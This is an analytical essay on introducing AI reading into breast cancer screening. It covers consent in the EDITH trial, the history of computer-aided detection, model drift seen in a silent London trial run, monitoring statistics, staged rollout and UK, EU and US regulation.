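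The fairest starting point is probably to recall women at the same chance of cancer in every group, because that chance is the reason for recalling them. This requires a given score to correspond to the same chance of cancer in each group. It also means accepting lower sensitivity in groups where cancer is rarer, so a programme should publish all three measures for each group.

The approach can fail if the data understate a group's risk. Kelly and colleagues excluded women without cancer who had no later screen, which they note may have removed underserved women who could not attend regularly. If doctors have missed more cancers in a group, a model trained on their records will score that group's risk too low. The scores will match the records, and women who have already had too few tests will be offered even fewer.

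### What women are told

In the EDITH trial, AI will help to read most participants' mammograms. Women's screening invitations include a link to information about the trial. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), a woman can opt out by contacting the screening centre, or by telling staff when she books or attends. Two people then read her mammogram without AI. If she opts out after her appointment, the researchers will leave out her data, but any AI reading that has already happened "cannot be undone".

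Some women may wrongly think they have opted out of the use of AI. The National Data Opt-out lets people in England refuse the use of their health records for research and planning. A woman who has registered for it will still be placed in one of the trial's groups, and AI may still help to read her images, although the researchers will not collect her data. She has to tell the screening centre separately if she doesn't want AI involved.

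The information sheet openly discusses false positives, warning that AI may highlight more areas than human experts do, that this may mean more recalls, and that some women may feel anxious. It describes the risk from extra radiation as extremely small. However, it does not mention overdiagnosis or give numbers for extra recalls, although the researchers have set a limit of two more per 1,000 women. A few sentences could cover both.

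Few women opt out when they are included by default. In Kelly and colleagues' live trial run, 43 women opted out, and the dataset had 10,878 cases. Most women may have been content, or may not have read the notice. ScreenTrustMRI asked for written consent, and about two-thirds of the invited women did not take part. The different approaches to consent make sense, because EDITH changes who reads an image the woman was having anyway, while ScreenTrustMRI added an injection, a scan and a 17% chance of recall.

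Women who opt out also lose more when software chooses who gets a test. A woman who refuses AI reading in EDITH still has two expert readers, so she loses little. If a programme used software to allocate MRI scans, a woman who refused to be scored would lose her chance of a scan, unless the programme gave her another way to qualify, such as breast density or family history.

A woman with a low score would normally get the usual all-clear letter and might never learn that software had ranked her. If she didn't know, she could not question the score or use it to decide whether to seek a private scan. The letter could tell her that software had selected some women for an extra scan, that it had not selected her, and that she should still report any change in her breasts.

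## Why the accounting should come before deployment, and the case against waiting

American clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier kind of mammogram software, before anyone had counted its false alarms in everyday use. CAD marked suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

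### What computer-aided detection changed

The first large study of CAD in ordinary clinics appeared in 2007, nine years after the approval. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres in three states. Seven of the centres started using CAD during the study, so the team could compare their results before and after they adopted it.

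Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009.

| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, with CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
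| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |

At Fenton's seven centres, specificity fell by three percentage points and biopsies rose by 20%, while the number of cancers found barely changed. The team estimated that CAD caused 156 false-positive recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each extra woman diagnosed. The recall estimate seems too low, because recalls rose by 31 per 1,000 and cancers found by 0.05 per 1,000, which is about 600 recalls for each extra cancer. The team probably got the lower figure by attributing the rise in sensitivity to CAD, though that rise could have been due to chance.

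The study had weaknesses. The seven centres had chosen to buy CAD. Also, only 156 women screened with it had cancer, so a modest improvement in detection could have gone unnoticed.

Lehman and colleagues had many more cancers (3,159) and still found no improvement, but they found no loss of specificity either. One possible reason is that radiologists had learned to ignore the marks, and another is that digital images had replaced film. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer. Among the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% against 89.6%), though Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this result comes from a subgroup.

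By 2009, CAD's main fault was that it cost more than $400 million a year without finding more cancers, apart from some extra in situ disease that might never have harmed anyone. False alarms were no longer the main problem, so a programme that counted only false positives would have approved CAD.

CAD may have been more useful where two people read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial that randomised 31,057 women, suggested that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. The American studies did not test whether CAD could save a reader, which is a different benefit from making a single reader more accurate.

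Current models are much better than CAD. CAD programs put up to four marks on the average mammogram, while the Google model drew about one false box for every eight women without cancer. Today's software also had good results in MASAI, a large randomised trial, and CAD never had such a result in the United States. CAD's failure is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a new model will be.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography shows what can happen when use comes before evidence. Fenton's results did not reverse the trend towards using it. By 2012, radiologists were using CAD on 83% of the screening mammograms in the research network that both studies drew on. Clinics had bought the software, insurers were paying for it, and a radiologist who switched it off might have worried about being blamed for a missed cancer.

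### A trial run at twelve London sites

Kelly and colleagues tried Google's model on live mammograms in the winter of 2023–24, at 12 sites run by two London screening services. The deployment was silent, meaning the model's output did not affect anyone's care. The team had chosen the operating points using mammograms from about 2016.

| Share of women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
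| First weeks: model | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First weeks: first human reader | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| After adjustment: model | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| After adjustment: first human reader | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The model flagged 6.5% of women in the study of stored mammograms, but almost twice that share in the first weeks at these two services. It flagged about 440 of the 3,678 women there, while the first readers flagged about 175.

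The model could still tell cancer from healthy tissue. Given one breast with cancer and one without, it scored the one with cancer higher about 98% of the time, the same as on the stored images. But its scores had shifted, so a cut-off that had suited the older images now flagged many more healthy women.

Kelly and colleagues blame several changes over the eight years between the two sets of images. The services had installed newer X-ray machines, including a type that had already produced far more flags in the stored images. Human readers had become more selective, especially at service 2, which widened the gap between them and the model. The mix of women also varied from week to week.

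The team reviewed the figures after about two weeks and raised the cut-offs. Service 1 then barely met their limit of two percentage points above the first reader, but service 2 was still 5.3 points above. A further adjustment could have lowered the rate but would have missed some cancers, and the whole trial run included only 73 cancers, too few to measure that loss reliably.

No woman had an extra recall because of the model's flags, since two people read each mammogram in the usual way and never acted on the model's output. If the model had been the second reader, most of its extra flags would have gone to arbitration, and the panels would suddenly have had many more cases to review, with little reason to trust the flags.

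The trial run also exposed problems that testing on stored images could not. The national breast screening software had no way to accept a model's result automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the model does not supply. Eight of the nine services the team interviewed still used paper to pass cases from one reader to the next.

A silent run shows how many women a model would flag, but not how many of those flags arbitrators would uphold or what the clinics would find.

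### Would monitoring after launch be enough?

The London team spotted the problem in two weeks by looking only at the share of women flagged. A service could therefore argue that it doesn't need an account in advance, because it can switch the model on, watch the figures and adjust.

How well that works depends on how many women a service must screen before a change stands out from chance. To compare two equal groups, the approximate number needed in each is:

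n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies the formula to a service that screens 50,000 women a year with the model and has a comparison group of the same size. Its starting rate of nine cancers per 1,000 women matches England's.

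| Change | Women needed in each group | Time to screen them |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls rise from 4% to 5% | 6,700 | 7 weeks |
| Recalls rise from 4.0% to 4.2% | 154,000 | 3 years |
| Cancers found rise from 9 to 10 per 1,000 | 148,000 | 3 years |
| Cancers found fall from 9 to 8 per 1,000 | 132,000 | 2 years 8 months |
| Interval cancers fall from 3.0 to 2.6 per 1,000 | 274,000 | 5 years 6 months, plus up to 3 years' follow-up |

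The first row supports launching and monitoring. A one-point rise in recalls would probably show within two months, after about 67 extra recalls. That is a small burden if the model turns out to be good.

The other rows support their case less well. If the model missed one more cancer in every 1,000 women, the service would miss about 130 more cancers before it had a good chance of noticing. A rise of two recalls per 1,000, the most that the EDITH trial will accept, would take about three years to detect. So the only harm the service would notice quickly is a large rise in recalls.

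CAD followed this pattern. Fenton's team needed only 31,186 mammograms read with the software to see the rise in recalls clearly, but they estimated that they would need about 750,000, half of them read with CAD, to test its effect on sensitivity reliably.

The same arithmetic should worry a supplier with a good model. Suppose the model raises recalls by one percentage point and finds one more cancer per 1,000 women screened. After seven weeks, the clinic has 67 more women to see and about seven more cancers, too few to distinguish from chance. A manager with a full clinic could sensibly switch the model off before anyone learned how much it helped. The service can avoid this by agreeing beforehand how many extra recalls it will accept for each extra cancer found, and how long it will wait before judging the model.

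Pooling data across services would make the comparison much faster. If half of England's screening used the model, each group would include about 148,000 women after seven weeks. But the comparison is reliable only if the two groups are alike, and services that volunteer first may have better staff or newer machines. Assigning services or clinic days at random solves that problem, but somebody has to arrange it before the launch.

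Monitoring also needs a baseline, because a service that didn't measure its biopsies, clinic hours or waiting times before deployment can't tell whether the model changed them. Even with good records, a small change is hard to detect in one week's figures. A service of this size sees only about 960 women a week, so with a steady underlying recall rate of 4%, its weekly rate would normally range from 2.8% to 5.2% by chance.

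### The case against waiting

Delay harms people too. If a model found one more cancer per 1,000 women, screening in England would find about 2,150 more a year. Gerald Lip, who led the GEMINI study, told Caffrey (2026, *The future of AI in breast screening*) that AI is already finding cancers that might otherwise have gone undetected for another two or three years.

Not all of those women would be better off. In MASAI, readers using AI found about 76 more cancers, and 11 fewer interval cancers followed. If England saw the same proportions, about 310 of the 2,150 would otherwise have appeared as interval cancers within two years. In Hill and Roadevin's simulation, replacing one reader with AI prevented 39 deaths per 100,000 women over their years of screening, or roughly 120 deaths for each year of screening in England. The estimate assumes that the extra cancers are as dangerous as the ones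 human readers find, but anyone who wants to wait should take it seriously.

Staff shortages make the existing system a weaker alternative than it looks on paper. Lip says Denmark brought in AI because it could not recruit enough readers and women's screening was running late. A service in that position can't choose prompt double reading over AI because it doesn't have the staff, and some of the women already waiting for mammograms have cancer.

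Long trials can also produce results about software that nobody uses any more. EDITH will follow women for up to four years after enrolment ends in late 2028, according to ISRCTN. By then, suppliers will probably have replaced the trial's models several times. CAD's manufacturer had updated its program before Fenton's results appeared, and could always say that the newer version was better.

Some tools may also reduce false alarms, as the Danish programme's figures and the Google model's results at first screens suggest. Where they do, each month that counting delays deployment means more needless recalls as well as later diagnoses.

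Critics of delay could also object that AI would be held to a stricter standard than human readers. In the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, human readers recalled between 3.2% and 4.9% of women. The service with the highest recall rate found 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women and the one with the lowest found 8.5, a difference that chance could easily explain. The first service therefore recalled 17 more women per 1,000 with no clear gain, yet nobody required it to stop screening until it had justified those recalls. National standards cap recall rates, but the caps are loose enough to allow this.

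Lip concludes that "AI works when used responsibly". That is fair for the best-tested tools, though much depends on how responsibly AI is used. A service that relied on MASAI's results to buy the model that did so badly in Derby would have made a serious mistake.

The case against waiting is strongest when a programme must have proof of fewer deaths before it uses AI at all. It is much weaker when the programme only has to count workload and harm first, because most of that count takes weeks or months. Suppose the service with 50,000 women a year runs a model silently for eight weeks, while it screens about 7,700 women. If the model would have found one more cancer per 1,000, about eight women are diagnosed later than they could have been. If the model behaved as it did in London, the silent run would also spare the service more than 500 extra flags. Eight later diagnoses are a real harm,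 but few services would accept that many unexplained flags to avoid them.

### Starting small

A programme can reduce both kinds of harm by introducing a model in stages and keeping the means to withdraw it. Official advice in Britain is moving this way. The UK National Screening Committee's May 2026 statements support phased, reversible introductions of promising tests. In September 2026 an independent commission on AI in healthcare recommended authorising new models in stages, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) from the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator. Under this approach, which the commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates, a new model would work under close supervision until it had proved safe and effective in real use.

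In a staged rollout for breast screening, each service might first run the model silently on its own machines and set the operating point from recent images. A few services, chosen at random from those willing, would then use the model as second reader, with human arbitration and some spare clinic appointments. If recalls stayed within the agreed limit, more services would join. Until it had results on interval cancers, the programme would keep enough trained second readers to go back to double reading.

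Each stage needs a rule for stopping, and the rule has its own false alarms. Suppose a service normally recalls 4% of women and pauses the model whenever the rate over four weeks exceeds 4.6%. If the model really had raised recalls to 5%, the rule would catch it within the first four weeks about 87% of the time. But if nothing had changed, chance alone would trip the rule about once every two or three years. A tighter limit would catch problems sooner and interrupt good models more often. (The variation in London was large, so a real service might need a looser limit than this.)

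Staging still can't measure deaths, and it can't measure overdiagnosis within any useful time, so a programme that reaches the last stage may still be finding many harmless cancers. It can also miss harm to small groups. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison for one group takes 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. If a group made up 5% of the women at our service, reaching that number would take four to six years of screening.

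Reversing a decision to deploy AI is also hard. Second readers who have moved to other work may not come back, and a manager who has spent the savings will be reluctant to give them up. CAD was easy to switch off, but its use kept growing. A programme should therefore write down the conditions for withdrawal before launch, and let someone whose budget doesn't depend on the savings decide whether to withdraw.

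If the model is good, staging also leaves women at services that join late without it for a year or two longer than women elsewhere. Choosing the early services at random makes that fairer, but it does not bring those women's diagnoses forward.

### What the account should contain

The account should describe one version of a model, in one role, at one operating point. Changing any of these can change the results, so a figure for "AI in breast screening" is no use to a service deciding what to buy. The table lists the items and when a programme could first have a reasonable figure for each.

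| Item | What the programme should state | When it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Flags and arbitrations | Number per 1,000 women, by type of machine and for first and later screens | After a silent run |
| Cases the model can't read | Share of women, and who reads their images | After a silent run |
| Recalls | Extra recalls per 1,000 women, and how many end with no cancer found | First live stage |
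| Biopsies and follow-up | Extra biopsies, early repeat scans and operations, with results | First live stage |
| Staff time | Hours gained or lost for each type of staff, including clinic staff | First live stage |
| Waiting times | Change for recalled women and for patients with symptoms | First live stage |
| Distress and attendance | Results of a breast-specific questionnaire, and the share who return | Months for distress, one round for attendance |
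| Cancers found | Extra cancers, by type, size and grade | Years for one service, months if services pool data |
| Interval cancers | Change per 1,000 women | One full round, about three years |
| Overdiagnosis | A range, with the assumptions behind it | Never exactly |
| Acceptable exchange | The most false-positive recalls the programme will accept for each extra cancer | Before anyone sees the results |
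| Stopping rule | The limits, and the person who decides | Before launch |

The programme can complete only some of these items before the model affects anyone. For the rest, it should publish a forecast before launch and replace it with real figures as they arrive. Even a wrong forecast can help a service notice problems. If the service expects 150 fewer clinic appointments a year and gets 500 more, it knows that something has gone wrong, whereas without the forecast it might blame the queue on a busy winter.

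The item on overdiagnosis addresses an objection to the whole exercise. In *AI in breast cancer screening may do more harm than good*, Whitaker (2025) argues that false positives are the wrong thing to worry about, since AI doesn't seem to increase them. He says that for every woman whose life mammography saves, three others are treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. In his view, software that finds more cancers could lead to more of this unnecessary treatment while its false-positive figures look excellent.

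Whitaker's ratio is one of many estimates, and he goes further than most experts when he says that better treatment has cancelled out screening's benefit. The UK National Screening Committee still credits the English programme with preventing 1,300 deaths a year. But he is right that a model could produce no false positives and still do harm. The early sign would be a rise in low-grade and in situ cancers with no later fall in interval cancers. Part of this pattern appeared with CAD, when in situ disease rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found at Fenton's centres. A programme should therefore list extra cancers by type and grade rather than count them all as benefits.

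Acceptability is easier to measure. Lip reports that only 124 women opted out of GEMINI after about 15,000 invitations. That suggests little hostility to AI as an extra check, though women might feel differently about a model that replaces a reader.

### What the authorities ask for

British authorities ask for most of this account before they will recommend AI in the screening programme. Public Health England's *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI* (2021) told services to use AI only in research until there was proof that it worked. They also needed approval from regional commissioners and a research advisory committee.

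The UK National Screening Committee then set out the evidence it wanted in *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022). It says a model should maintain or improve specificity and should not be judged on sensitivity alone. The committee also wants to know what kinds of cancer the model finds and what happens to interval cancers. It requires prospective studies because stored images can't show how staff will respond to the software.

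The UK National Screening Committee's June 2026 guidance on new screening tests in general covers much of the rest. Proposals need peer-reviewed evidence that the test measures what it is supposed to, identifies people with the disease in the population concerned, and improves the pathway as a whole.

The UK National Screening Committee has not published how many false positives it would accept for each extra cancer found. According to its *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023), a new way of reading mammograms must find at least as many cancers as current practice and be "just as good at saying there is no cancer". Taken literally, that would rule out a model that found 50 more cancers and caused one more false alarm. The committee may not intend so strict a standard, since EDITH allows a small rise in recalls, but a supplier reading the two documents would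 not know which standard applied.

The MHRA decides whether a product may be sold in Britain, so a company can have permission to sell a model that the screening committee does not recommend. To strengthen the regulator's role, the commission on AI in healthcare recommends monitoring each product throughout its working life, stronger enforcement powers, and a public way to look up safety problems with a particular device. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the commission as saying that present rules "were largely designed for products that are more static".

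That remark applies to fixed software as well as software that keeps learning. Lip points out that the models used in screening are fixed versions that don't change by themselves. The London model was fixed too, yet its flag rate nearly doubled, so fixed models also need lifelong monitoring. None of the commission's proposals is law yet, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says the government will respond separately.

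In the European Union, a company needs a CE mark before it can sell screening software. According to Lip, the mark shows that a product meets regulatory, safety and performance requirements. EU law also requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. But the mark doesn't cover a programme's own clinics, machines or waiting lists. Each country decides whether to use the software in screening. Lip says that seven EU countries already use AI in radiology, and that Sweden is about to replace double reading with one reader and AI.

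The United States has no national breast screening programme that could require this accounting. The FDA judges the product and may do so without considering clinical benefit, as its handling of the Galleri blood test showed. Federal rules require mammography centres to follow up positive results and review them every year, but those reviews cover a new model only once it is in use. The closest equivalent to a programme's decision is an insurer's decision to pay. Medicare's 2002 decision to pay for CAD did more to spread it than FDA approval had. Some American women now pay to have AI added to the reading of their mammograms, according to Caffrey. An insurer that asked for the items in the table before agreeing to cover a model would have more influence over its use than any US regulator.
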